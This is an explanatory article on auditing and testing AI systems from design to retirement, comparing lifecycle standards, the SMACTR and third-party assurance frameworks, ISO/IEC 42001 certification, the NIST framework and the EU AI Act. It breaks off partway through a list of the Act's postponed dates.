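# Auditing and Testing AI Systems from Design to Retirement

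## Audits, tests and the life of an AI system

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured examination of the system, or of the organisation responsible for it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. A test is a narrower procedure that exercises a system or one of its parts and compares the result with an expected one. Developers, their customers and regulators use both to decide whether a system is fit to release and fit to keep in use. They disagree about how much the examination has to cover. Some auditors follow a system from first proposal to shutdown and also examine the people and paperwork around it. Others think a good measurement of what the system does is more useful than a study of how it was developed.

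### Models and systems

A model turns inputs into outputs. In machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit example data, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. An AI system is the model together with the software, data, people and procedures involved in using it. *Information technology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), the field's standard vocabulary, defines an AI system more narrowly as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This definition does not specify whether the operators are part of the system.

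The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024), the Indian edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 5338, describes AI software for finding defects in wind turbine blades. The model marks regions of a blade for a person to inspect. The system therefore includes the model, the inspector and whatever rule determines what happens to a cracked blade. Even if the model marked every crack, the system could let cracked blades through if the inspector skipped half of the marked regions.

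### Tests, evaluations, audits and assurance

The developers of the blade software gave it a blind test with two thresholds. The regions it marked had to contain at least 95 per cent of the defects and make up no more than 20 per cent of all regions. The second threshold was needed because a model could find every defect by marking the whole blade, which would save no work. Only a model that met both thresholds went into use.

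That test is an example of verification, which checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that the system serves its intended purpose in its real setting. For the blades, validation would mean finding out whether a factory that uses the software ships fewer defective blades. The appendix to ISO/IEC 5338 reviews a published collection of AI use cases for examples of each activity, and it reports several for verification and none for validation. The form contributors used to describe their cases seems to have had no heading for validation, which may partly explain the gap.

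The words "validation" and "verification" can mislead newcomers. In machine learning, developers use "validation data" to choose between candidate models and separate "test data" to measure the final one. Neither has much to do with validation in the engineer's sense. In writing on audits, "verification" often means confirming a particular claim by a company, such as how much computing power it used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way. It keeps "evaluation" as the broad term for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that operates it, so tests and interviews with engineers are both ways to evaluate.

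Researchers define audit and assurance differently. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, take their distinction from business accounting, where an audit reviews a firm's statements and records, while assurance also covers the processes that produced them. For AI, they use "audit" to mean an examination of outcomes, mostly after release, that looks for failures to comply. Assurance also covers process, runs throughout development and use, and aims at improvement, with the audit as one of its elements. Brundage and colleagues define an audit more broadly, as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and assurance as the degree of confidence that the audit gives to those who rely on it. Kim and colleagues would call much of this auditing assurance. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit"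 in the broad sense, among them Raji and colleagues, whose SMACTR framework covers the whole of development.

In the wide sense of the word, which causes less trouble, an audit can examine outcomes, processes or both, as long as it has stated criteria and a reported conclusion. Assurance is justified confidence in a claim about a system, together with the work that produces that confidence. Audits and tests are two sources of assurance.

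### The stages of a lifecycle

ISO/IEC 22989 divides the life of an AI system into eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. ISO/IEC 5338 provides most of the detail about the work done in these stages.

At *inception* an organisation decides what the system is for, how well it has to perform, and whether to use AI at all, since a conventional program may be enough. A usable performance requirement includes both a score and the conditions under which the system must achieve it. ISO/IEC 5338 gives the example of a model that tells cats from dogs in 90 per cent of daytime photographs that show the whole animal. Projects go wrong at this stage when planners consult too narrow a range of people, or when they rely on personal data that privacy law does not allow them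 to reuse.

During *design and development*, the team gathers and labels data, picks an algorithm and trains the model. Bad data can harm every later stage. In one famous case, a model trained to recognise wolves from pictures all taken in winter had learned to detect snow. Test pictures from the same source would also have contained snow and hidden the mistake, which is why the standard recommends test data from a different source.

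*Verification and validation* end in a decision on whether the system is good enough to release. Reading the code is central to ordinary software review but helps little with a machine learning model, because the model's behaviour depends on parameters that no programmer wrote and that people can seldom interpret. Engineers have to test the model statistically, using sets of inputs and desired outputs. The risk at this stage is that they stop at verification and treat a good score on a dataset as proof that the system is useful.

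*Deployment* puts the system into its working environment, along with support staff and training for users. At this stage, the organisation decides how it will monitor the system and update the model. It also has to watch for slight differences between the deployed model and the one the team tested. These can arise when engineers convert the model to another format, for instance to fit it into a device that supports only some of the software used in development.

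During *operation and monitoring*, the organisation assigns people to run the system, records incidents and decides which ones need action. Unfamiliar inputs can cause behaviour that earlier tests did not reveal.

*Continuous validation* checks whether a system's performance is declining. Data drift means that the inputs no longer resemble the training data. Concept drift means that the right answer for a given input has changed, as when economic changes alter the price of a piece of land. The team decides how often to check, and when to retrain the model, return to an earlier version or switch to a safer substitute. Checking against old test data won't reveal concept drift, because the answers in that data are also out of date. ISO/IEC 22989 ties this stage to systems that keep learning in use. ISO/IEC 5338 extends it to all systems, since conditions can change even when the model doesn't.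 *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025), a proposal for managing the quality of high-risk systems, highlights this extension.

During *re-evaluation*, the owner acts on such findings. They can repair the system, train a new model from scratch, change the specification or contract to match what the system has learned to do, or retire the system. Changing the specification may be reasonable, but any system will pass a specification rewritten to match its behavior.

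At *retirement*, the owner decides what to delete, what to keep and what to reuse. The Australian government's guidance, *Decommission*, applies this to the entire production system and warns that handling it badly can lead to unauthorised access and data breaches. Deleting everything would also be a mistake, because organisations may have a duty to retain some records and later investigators would have little to examine. For safety-related systems, ISO/IEC 5338 requires an audit trail that includes the origin of the data, the analysis of risks and the main decisions.

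Other schemes divide the lifecycle into fewer stages. The Australian government's *AI system lifecycle* has three: discover, operate and retire. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) summarises a four-stage scheme from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which ends with operation and monitoring and has no stage for retirement.

Real projects do not follow any of these lists in order. A team whose system fails verification goes back to design, and many software teams develop and operate at the same time. *Fair by design* (2024), a study of how to justify claims about the fairness of AI systems, describes longer loops, in which complaints during user training can send developers back to an earlier stage and a significant update may reopen the question of whether the system was a good idea.

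Loops also make it hard to say when one system ends and another begins. ISO/IEC 22989 treats replacing a model with a more advanced version as part of retirement, whereas *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* treats it as maintenance. One draft of the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, provided that a substantial modification ends a system's life and creates a new system. The choice matters because a new system needs a new examination, while a maintained one may be able to keep its old approval.

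### Who audits, and what they examine

In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or partner examines the supplier, as when a hospital inspects a diagnostic tool before buying it. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines the organisation.

Each arrangement has a weakness. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes internal audits as useful for improving a product before release, but outsiders place little trust in them, partly because companies rarely publish the results. According to ISO/IEC 5338, the terms on which a customer accepts a dataset are very hard to formalise. External auditors have more credibility, but they may lack access to the data and records they need. If they arrive only after release, people may already have been harmed by the time anyone fixes the fault, as Verma and colleagues point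 out.

Definitions of "third party" vary. Kim and colleagues apply the term to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, could include someone from another department of the same organization. Brundage and colleagues require third parties to be free from commercial and political influence.

Audits also differ in what they examine. An outcome audit examines what a system does. ProPublica, an American news organisation, carried out a well-known outcome audit of COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and reported racial bias in its results. A process audit examines how an organisation builds and runs its systems, including its governance, quality controls and records. A process audit of COMPAS would have examined what checks for bias the vendor made before selling the software and who had the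 authority to stop the sale.

Kim and colleagues combine the two kinds because, they argue, each gives an incomplete signal of quality. They acknowledge that their framework rests on the widely held premise that good processes lead to good systems, and that they do not try to demonstrate this causal link. Doing so would take long studies across many fields.

### Hazard, harm and risk

The vocabulary of risk comes from product safety, and *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* finds that the EU law's procedure for managing risk closely resembles the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an older guide for writers of safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an automatic home heater powerful enough to make a bedroom dangerously hot. Harm is the injury itself, such as heatstroke in a sleeping infant. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity, so a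 rare event can still be a serious risk if the injury is grave.

If the manufacturer adds a cut-off that stops the heater at a fixed temperature, whatever the control software does, the hazard remains but the harm becomes much less likely. It could still occur if the cut-off sticks or an installer sets it too high. The risk that remains with the control in place is called the residual risk, and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable. A test of how well the software predicts room temperature would give that person no information about the cut-off.

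### Where the two sides part

Those who favour the lifecycle view hold that, for most AI systems, an examination has to cover the system's whole life and the organisation around it. Brundage and colleagues, who write about the most capable general-purpose systems, argue that risk emerges from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and the way a company governs itself. Even rigorous tests of a model in isolation can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about the whole system. A finding can also become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer alters the model or users change their habits.

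The opposing view is that we can learn most of what can be known about a system from well-made tests of its behaviour. A system harms people through its behaviour, which outsiders can measure repeatedly and compare. Nobody can determine how a model will behave by reading its parameters, so even a lifecycle standard such as ISO/IEC 5338 relies on statistical tests to assess the model itself. A bad system may also have perfect paperwork, and a sceptic would ask for the causal evidence that Kim and colleagues concede is missing.

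At the turbine factory, a tester with this outlook would bring a fresh set of blades with known defects and count how many defects the software found. A lifecycle auditor would want the same count, and would also ask who chose the 95 per cent figure, whether inspectors looked at every marked region, and who would hear about it if the factory changed the shape of its blades.

The two sides part on four questions:

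- Does a test passed before release predict safety in use?
- How long does an audit finding stay valid once the system and its surroundings begin to change?
- Do audited processes make systems safer, and at what cost?
- Who should audit, with what access, and who should pay?

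## Auditing a system at every stage of its development

Outside audits of AI systems usually start after release, when developers may no longer be able to trace a fault to the decision that caused it. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed that a company's own auditors work alongside its developers from the first product proposal until launch. They named their procedure SMACTR after its five steps: scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection. All but one of the nine authors worked at Google.

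Part of their argument is that employees have more access than outsiders. An outsider can often only send inputs to a finished model and study the outputs, because companies tend to guard training data and earlier versions of a model as trade secrets. An employee can look at both and ask an engineer why the team chose one dataset over another.

The authors also want auditors to look for harms that ordinary quality checks miss. They compare AI systems to a power plant that produces electricity reliably while polluting the land around it. Software can pass every reliability test and still treat people unfairly. Since the industry has no agreed ethical standard, SMACTR auditors measure a system against the principles its maker has published, such as fairness or privacy. The audit is therefore only as strict as those principles, which the authors acknowledge critics have called vague.

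In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) tried out a lifecycle audit on two real systems and saw how much timing matters. The first was a tool that recommends settings for a safety component to the engineers who calibrate it. The tool was close to market, and the auditors could no longer get some of the data and models from its development. The second was the vision module of GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with rehabilitation exercises and stops if it detects pain in a patient's face. GARMI was still a research project, and its data and models were not yet available. The auditors could at least tell GARMI's developers which records to start keeping, whereas it was too late to do that for the calibration tool.

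### The five steps of SMACTR

Raji and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a fictional consultancy that has adopted five principles, including fairness, safety and privacy. A client wants a smile detector for its photo booths that triggers the camera when the customer smiles. The worst outcome seems to be a dissatisfied customer.

*Scoping* sets the aims of the audit. The product team supplies a requirements document and a statement of the principles it means to follow. The auditors write an ethical review, which asks who the system is likely to affect and how, and a social impact assessment, which records possible harms and their severity. They hardly examine the system itself at this point. The authors want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the review, because developers often cannot see their own assumptions. At the end of this step, the auditors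 decide which harms to investigate. For the photo booth, the only two are inconvenience and the camera's failure to detect some customers.

In *mapping*, the auditors find out who is building the system and how its parts fit together. They list the people involved, chart the development process and review records of earlier versions. They also interview staff, because decisions that each make sense on their own can combine badly. The auditors then begin a failure mode and effects analysis, a systematic list of the ways a product could fail and the consequences, which they use to decide which risks to test first. The smile detector's failures would mainly affect people who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people, and people whose culture expects a serious face in a formal photograph.

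*Artefact collection* means gathering the records of development. The auditors draw up a checklist of the documents that should exist, and the product and engineering teams hand them over. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or require the team to do so. They then decide whether they have enough documentation to continue. The photo booth records describe CelebA, the collection of face photographs used to develop the detector. It is reasonably balanced between men and women, but about 78 per cent of the people in it are 45 or younger, and its mix of skin tones is also uneven.

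The auditors also do the *Testing*. They start with the risks they ranked highest and try inputs designed to provoke those failures, a method called adversarial testing. They chart the results, rating each risk high, mid or low by its likelihood and severity, to decide which principles are in danger. They find that the smile detector works less well for some groups that are rare in CelebA, which threatens the fairness principle. The detector also handles images of faces, which raises a privacy risk.

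In *reflection*, the auditors compare the results with the expectations they recorded during scoping, and work with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks. They also write a summary report and assemble a design history file, so that later readers can reconstruct the main decisions. The company's leaders then decide whether to launch, change or abandon the product. The consultancy might retrain the detector on more varied faces, ask customers for permission on the screen, and leave the automatic trigger off by default. It could then approve the booth with confidence. The other hypothetical client wants a tool to screen for child abuse, and for that project this stage might end in cancellation.

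### Why testing comes fourth

To rate a risk, the auditors need to know its likelihood and severity. The tests help them estimate likelihood, but they judge severity from the impact assessment and the interviews. An error rate of 5 per cent would be a nuisance in a photo booth, but in a tool that screens for child abuse it could mean that a child dies or a family is wrongly separated.

The earlier steps also determine which inputs the auditors try. Suppose a tester who knew nothing about the booth set aside some CelebA photographs and measured how often the detector recognised a smile. These photographs would have the same shortage of older faces as the training photographs, so the tester would learn little about how well the detector works for older customers. The tester would also miss the booth's failure to photograph people who want a serious portrait. The detector would correctly find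 no smile, and the booth would not take their picture. Improving the model's accuracy would not fix this, because the fault lies in the choice of a smile as the trigger.

The drawback of this order is that auditors mostly test for failures that somebody has already imagined. Raji and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that risk-based governance has missed the most profound effects of new technology, as in the 2008 financial crisis. They recommend asking open-ended "what if" questions, involving a wide range of reviewers, and updating the failure analysis after each round of tests. Benbouzid and colleagues go a little further and encourage auditors to devise their own tests wherever the developers' testing looks poorly thought out, though they accept that this makes audits harder to compare.

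SMACTR also lacks a pass mark, so if the detector works better for one group than another, engineers cannot use it to decide how small the gap has to be before they launch. Raji and colleagues hope the field will develop thresholds like those in safety engineering, but do not propose any. Both of their cases are invented, so the paper does not show whether SMACTR finds faults in real products that a company would otherwise have missed.

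### Model cards and datasheets as audit evidence

Model cards and datasheets feature heavily in the artefact collection step. A model card accompanies a model and describes its intended use, how its developers built it, how well it performs for different groups of people, and its known risks. A datasheet accompanies a dataset and explains how people collected the data, whether anyone reviewed the collection for ethical problems, and whether the data is about people. The term "datasheet" comes from the electronics industry, where a datasheet lists a component's operating characteristics and test results.

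Benbouzid and colleagues distinguish between information that developers disclose and information that auditors obtain through their own access to the system. Model cards and datasheets are disclosures, so an auditor who has nothing else must trust that they are correct. An auditor who can also query the model can check the claims in its card.

Many public model cards contain little that anyone could check. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. All but two had a model card, and about three quarters had fields specifically about safety. But the safety sections often consisted of general warnings, for example that a model may produce harmful content, without saying how the developer tested for this or what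 failures it saw, so an auditor could not repeat the tests. The amount of detail depended on the developer and was almost unrelated to the model's popularity.

Other counts show similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that over 90 of 100 model cards described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 60 listed uses to avoid. An older analysis of 32,111 cards, summarised in *ES-Trace* (2026), found that evaluation was among the sections developers filled in least. The two results on evaluation may conflict because naming a metric is easier than explaining a test. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined inventories of models' components and found that basic details were common but meaningful descriptions were largely missing.

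An auditor who checked only whether a model card exists would therefore pass nearly all of the 500 models, so auditors have to judge the content of the cards. Auditors inside the company have an advantage because they can send an inadequate card back to the team that wrote it.

### A framework for third-party assessors

SMACTR is for a company's own staff. Kim and colleagues designed their framework mainly for assessors from outside the team, who would ideally examine a system after every stage of its development. The framework consists of a responsibility matrix, an interview protocol, a maturity matrix for scoring, and a template for the final report.

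The responsibility matrix deals with a common weakness in audit proposals. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents about audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. They found that fewer than half used the word "auditor", and that most of the documents left people's roles unclear. Kim and colleagues have the assessor begin by naming the people who fill six roles:

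- *leaders*, who set goals and policy;
- *designers*, who turn a business or policy need into a technical problem;
- *developers*, who prepare the data and train the model;
- *deployers*, who pilot the system and fit it into existing work;
- *end-users*, who act on its output;
- *impacted communities*, the people it affects and their representatives.

The matrix sets these roles against the stages of the lifecycle, with a cell for how much responsibility each role has at each stage. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because the answers vary between systems. The assessor uses the completed matrix to decide whom to question most closely about each stage.

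The assessor asks everyone some of the questions in the interview protocol, such as who should own the key decisions at a given stage, and chooses others according to the person's role. The assessor asks leaders which alternatives to AI they considered and what would make them shut the system down. Deployers explain how they would know when to return to an earlier version, and end-users describe how they turn the model's output into a decision. The assessor also collects the data, code, models and documentation.

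The assessor uses this material to score the 41 topics in the maturity matrix. Each topic gets a process score, based on the interviews, and an outcome score, based on the artefacts. Each score is 1 (lagging), 2 (basic), 3 (intermediate) or 4 (industry-leading).

The scoring for responding to harm shows how the process and outcome scores differ. A team gets a 2 for process if it has thought about how to respond but has not considered turning the model off. It gets a 2 for outcome if it has a procedure for restoring an earlier version, even if it has never tried it. For a 3, the team must have tested the procedure, given people defined roles and set up automatic alerts. A system can earn some high outcome scores before it has helped anyone, because "outcome" here includes procedures and documents as well as effects on people.

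From these scores the assessor works out a grade for each stage and one for the whole system:

1. The assessor did not have enough access to judge.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The lowest score decides the grade. If the assessor cannot score even one topic for lack of access, the whole system gets grade 1. If access is adequate, a single "lagging" score means grade 2 and a single "basic" score means grade 3 at best. A company therefore cannot make up for neglected monitoring with excellent work on its data. The drawback is that a system with one serious weakness gets the same overall grade as a system with thirty. To tell such systems apart, readers have to look at the stage grades and individual scores, which the final report also contains.

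### What the early testing found

Most proposals of this kind are published without being tested. Nearly two thirds of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed proposed a new approach to auditing instead of applying an existing one. Kim and colleagues, however, tested theirs on two systems in organisations with more than 1,000 employees each, and interviewed 11 people involved with them.

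The first system was a tool for tagging business documents at a private firm, which had already shut the project down. The researchers spoke to four employees, who between them had worked as leaders, designers, developers and deployers. The second system, still in testing, was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed seven people about it, three of them end-users.

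At the firm, an interviewee said that the project began because the business was eager to show it was doing something with AI. Leaders had pushed it forward with little evidence that it was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users at the start, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Users received it poorly in testing, and the firm never deployed it. At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know what effect the model had on the people it was supposed to help, but had no way to find out.

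A test of the document tagger's accuracy would not have revealed that its users didn't want it. Kim and colleagues argue that an assessment at the proposal stage would have made the failure cheaper, and they recommend starting at that stage when money is short. This is plausible, but everyone they interviewed already knew that the project had failed.

The researchers also presented the framework to six experts: three from large financial companies, two lawyers from a car manufacturer and a director of a non-profit organisation. Most of them thought it was sound, and they expected experienced assessors to learn it easily. But one found it too high-level, another thought it less suited to general-purpose AI, and three wanted changes for companies that build on someone else's model. Several warned that assessors might reach inconsistent judgements. The experts gave these opinions after a presentation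 of about ten minutes, without having used the framework.

Some participants in the pilots struggled with the questions. One end-user at the housing agency found the questions so far from everyday work that they doubted their answers had helped. They also thought that people in need of housing might not understand the questions at all. The researchers did not interview anyone from that group.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge limits to this evidence, most importantly that they collected no outcome data in either pilot, meaning the systems' data, performance results or documentation. They therefore tried out the interviews but not the half of the scoring that relies on artefacts. Their own rules, applied strictly, would have put both systems in grade 1, because nobody could have filled in the outcome scores. They also note that they studied only two systems, both in retrospect, and found their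 experts through personal contacts and referrals. They had used the first system to develop the scoring matrix and revise the questions, so only the second was a fresh trial.

The authors call their results exploratory. They say a proper test of effectiveness would be a randomised study that follows organisations over time and checks whether their systems improve. So far, the pilots show that structured interviews can reveal organisational problems, but they do not show that the framework makes AI systems safer.

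### What to test at each stage, and who decides

Neither framework covers a system's whole life, because SMACTR ends at launch and Kim and colleagues' stages end at monitoring. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), a comparison of assurance frameworks, rates SMACTR as relatively mature on auditing but finds no framework that is advanced in governance, operations and auditing at once.

The table below combines the two frameworks with suggestions from Benbouzid and colleagues. Because Kim and colleagues leave their responsibility matrix blank, the last column is based mostly on the roles to which they address their interview questions. None of the three sources covers retirement, so the last row extends their approach to the choices an owner faces when shutting a system down.

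| Stage | Test | Artefact | Decision | Role responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Compare the proposal with current practice and with a solution that does not use AI | Requirements document, social impact assessment | Whether to build the system | Leaders |
| Data collection and processing | Check the quality of the data and whether it represents the people concerned | Datasheet | Whether to use, extend or replace the data | Developers and designers |
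| Model building | Compare candidate models, including their results for different groups | Model card | Which model to take forward | Developers |
| Verification and validation | Try to provoke the highest-ranked failures, and run a trial in realistic conditions | Test results, risk chart | Whether to release, repair or abandon the system | Deployers for the tests, leaders for the decision |
| Deployment | Shuffle the system's recommendations to see whether users still pick the first | User guidance, rollout plan | Whether to extend the rollout | Designers and deployers |
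| Operation and monitoring | Measure performance regularly, and rehearse a return to an earlier version | Logs, incident records | Whether to keep, update or withdraw the system | Deployers, with a monitor whom leaders appoint |
| Retirement | Confirm that access has ended and that the necessary records survive | Audit trail | What to delete, keep or reuse | The system's owner |

The deployment test comes from the calibration pilot. The tool gave engineers a ranked list of settings, and they were supposed to use their own judgement to choose one. Benbouzid and colleagues suggested changing the order in a dry run. If engineers still chose the top setting when a better one was lower down, they were relying on the tool too much. The auditors also recommended logging the engineers' choices, which the company had not been doing.

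### Can a company audit itself?

Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine, so they have reasons to be lenient. Raji and colleagues concede this and warn that an audit can become a way to manage a company's reputation. They recommend that auditors follow a fixed procedure and a code of conduct, which makes it easier to notice when they cut corners. Auditors should also keep their own biases and their employer's in mind, and leave records that outsiders can examine later. Raji and colleagues cite surveys on tax compliance in which a fixed, vetted method helped persuade companies to respect an audit's results. They also say that internal audits work in industries such as aviation as one part of a wider system of checks.

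These safeguards protect the quality of the findings but do not require anyone to act on them. SMACTR auditors inform the decision on whether to launch, and the company's leaders can overrule them.

Outside auditors are more independent but often see much less. In *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), researchers examined the social network X with only part of its code. They kept a list of their dead ends. In their view, this list is what SMACTR's mapping and artefact collection steps produce when auditors cannot talk to the engineers or see undisclosed settings.

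Kim and colleagues want outside assessors to have internal access, which requires the company's consent. One of their experts could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to this, since internal teams know the business and its systems better. Kim and colleagues accept that companies currently have little incentive to take part. They suggest reducing the cost by concentrating on the earliest stage, and ask researchers to study whether publishing the reports regularly would put pressure on companies. They also worry that some companies would go through the process only for show.

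### Stages and iterative work

A second objection is that an audit organised by stages fits badly with real projects, which seldom follow the stages in order. *The algorithm journey map* traces how one healthcare organisation adopted an algorithm, and describes "an extremely messy process that is far from ideal". Reconstructing that process took numerous interviews and workshops, and the paper advises against doing this for every project. It does recommend a short standard label for every AI tool that a health service adopts.

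Raji and colleagues recognise that AI teams work quickly and revise constantly, which makes their work harder to audit than the document-heavy projects of aerospace or medicine. A machine learning model also mixes its data sources, so a change to one part can affect everything else. Raji and colleagues respond that written records of the system's purpose, data and model would help a team spot hazards earlier, and note that internal auditors are experimenting with faster, more iterative methods. They do not explain how often a team should repeat the five steps.

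Benbouzid and colleagues have a more developed answer. They criticise SMACTR for covering only internal audits and one phase of the lifecycle. In their own model, every phase is iterative. The team writes a specification before it builds anything, documents the work as it goes, and keeps checking quality. Critical phases end with an explicit decision to continue or stop. Auditors choose the phases that matter for a given system and mark the ones they have examined on a diagram, much as programmers track how much of their code their tests have run, so readers can see what was left out. For the calibration tool, they skipped data management because the data pipeline had already undergone considerable scrutiny.

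Iterative teams also leave records that an auditor can use. In *KI-Audit in der Arbeitswelt*, a German report on auditing AI in the workplace, Waltl and Becker explain that these teams keep backlogs, or lists of requested features, instead of one long requirements document. They give the example of a new employee who discovers that the company's chatbot cannot answer questions in English. The backlog shows that nobody had asked for a multilingual chatbot, so the remedy is to add a requirement. Some large systems receive several updates a day, and Waltl and Becker see such rapid change as a reason to examine the whole lifecycle.

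People in both of Kim and colleagues' pilots said that the stages blur together and repeat, and several had held more than one role. They still found it useful to discuss the stages separately. Kim and colleagues conclude that assessors need the skill to adapt the questions to each project. Staff turnover was harder to work around. The housing tool had gone through three versions of its development team, and one end-user found it difficult to answer questions about work done long before. Where the team kept no records, an assessor who arrives late has to rely on such memories.

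## Management systems, certification and the EU AI Act

Management system standards address the problem of missing records by requiring organisations to keep them routinely. A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to direct and check its work.

Supporters of this approach think that reliable AI systems come from organisations with controlled, documented procedures, and that outsiders can certify those procedures. Their main argument is that a company may change a model every few weeks, too often for outsiders to retest every version, while the procedure for testing and releasing versions changes far less often. If an outsider confirms that the procedure is sound and that staff follow it, customers have some reason to trust the next version as well as the current one. Manufacturers have long used ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management,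 in the same way.

A fictional company that sells software for sorting job applications illustrates how this works. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses of AI, so the company has legal duties in the EU and can also seek certification.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. Organisations that develop, supply or use AI can adopt it. Most of its clauses follow the same structure as other ISO management standards. The organisation decides which activities the management system covers, and its leaders set a policy and assign responsibilities. Staff then plan for risks, carry out the work, check the results and correct faults.

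The planning clauses contain much of what is specific to AI. The company has to assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat those risks, and consider the consequences for individuals and society. It compares its chosen measures with an annex of 38 controls on topics such as data quality, event logs and suppliers. It then writes a statement of applicability, in which it lists the controls it has adopted and explains why it has left out the others.

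One control requires the organisation to define and document how it will verify and validate its systems, and by what criteria. The standard leaves the choice of tests and passing scores to the organisation. The CV company, for example, might decide that its software must pick out at least 90 per cent of the applicants whom experienced recruiters would shortlist, and that this share may differ between men and women by no more than three percentage points.

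The company must also audit itself at planned intervals and report the results to its top management. When staff find a failure, they have to correct it, look for the cause and check that the correction worked.

### What the certifier's auditors sample

Certification is optional. A company that wants it hires a certifier, which follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rules for certifying any kind of management system. In the first stage of the initial audit, auditors read the main documents, such as the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, to decide whether the company is ready. In the second, they check whether staff do what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter surveillance audits during that time.

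Auditors cannot read every record in a large company, so they work from samples, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to state this in their report. At the CV company, they would probably choose a few software releases. For each one, they might ask for the risk assessment, the test criteria, the test report, the approval to release and any later complaints. They would also interview the tester and the manager who approved the release, to see whether their accounts match the records.

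If the auditors find that the team set the three-point limit after seeing the test results, or that a manager released a failed version without recording a reason, they report a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. The company has to address any major nonconformity before it can get its certificate.

The auditors would not normally run the software on applications of their own. If the company had decided to allow a gap of 20 points between men and women, and had documented that decision, the auditors could challenge the risk assessment behind it. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on the size of such a gap.

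ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. The general rules already require impartiality, so a certifier may not sell consultancy on the management systems it certifies. ISO/IEC 42006 covers what is specific to AI, including the knowledge an audit team needs and how long an audit should take. This knowledge matters because an auditor trained only in information security could read a test report without noticing that the developers had tested the model on its training data.

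### What the certificate covers

Three employees of BSI, a British standards body that also sells certification, compared the main standards in a presentation to potential clients, *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026). According to the presentation, ISO/IEC 42001 provides assurance about the organisation and its AI management system. A certificate therefore means that the sample the auditors checked gave them good reason to think the company runs its AI work as the standard requires. It does not cover how well the software sorts applications.

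ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, forbids a client from putting the certification mark on a product or using it in any other way that suggests the product itself has passed. BSI sells model testing as a separate service, which Naderi and colleagues describe as complementary to certification.

The company also chooses the scope of the certificate. It might certify one division and leave out another, so an employer buying the software should check that the certificate covers the team that builds it.

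A certificate does not include test scores, but it is still useful to that employer. If two products have similar scores, the employer can prefer the supplier whose certificate shows it has a procedure for noticing when scores fall.

### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a looser approach in its *AI Risk Management Framework*, first published in January 2023. Organisations use it voluntarily, and NIST does not certify them. The framework lists 72 outcomes to aim for under four functions.

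*Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's culture, and supports the other three. One of its outcomes is a procedure for shutting systems down safely. Under *map*, the organisation works out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. Most of the testing falls under *measure*, where staff choose metrics, evaluate the system and track its risks over time. Under *manage*, they use the results to decide whether development or deployment should go ahead, which risks to treat first, and how to respond to incidents.

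NIST groups testing, evaluation, verification and validation under the abbreviation TEVV and places these tasks throughout the lifecycle:

- During design and data collection, the team checks its assumptions. The CV company would ask whether past hiring decisions are a good guide to who can do a job.
- While building the model, developers validate and assess it.
- At deployment, staff test the whole system in its working environment, including how people use it and whether it complies with the law.
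- In operation, they monitor and retest the system, recalibrate the model, and track errors and incidents.

NIST recommends that the people who verify and validate a model be different from those who built it. It also recommends that organisations document risks they will not or cannot measure. That record would be valuable to an auditor because good test results don't show which tests were left out.

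The NIST framework states that it does not prescribe risk tolerance, so the organisation decides what is acceptable, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001 and SMACTR.

### The EU AI Act and its dates

The EU AI Act is binding law. It treats AI systems largely as products, which must meet requirements before a provider sells them or puts them into use. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems and were due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

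Neither the technical standards nor many of the national authorities were ready in time. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed these duties to two later dates:

- *2 December 2027* for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring;
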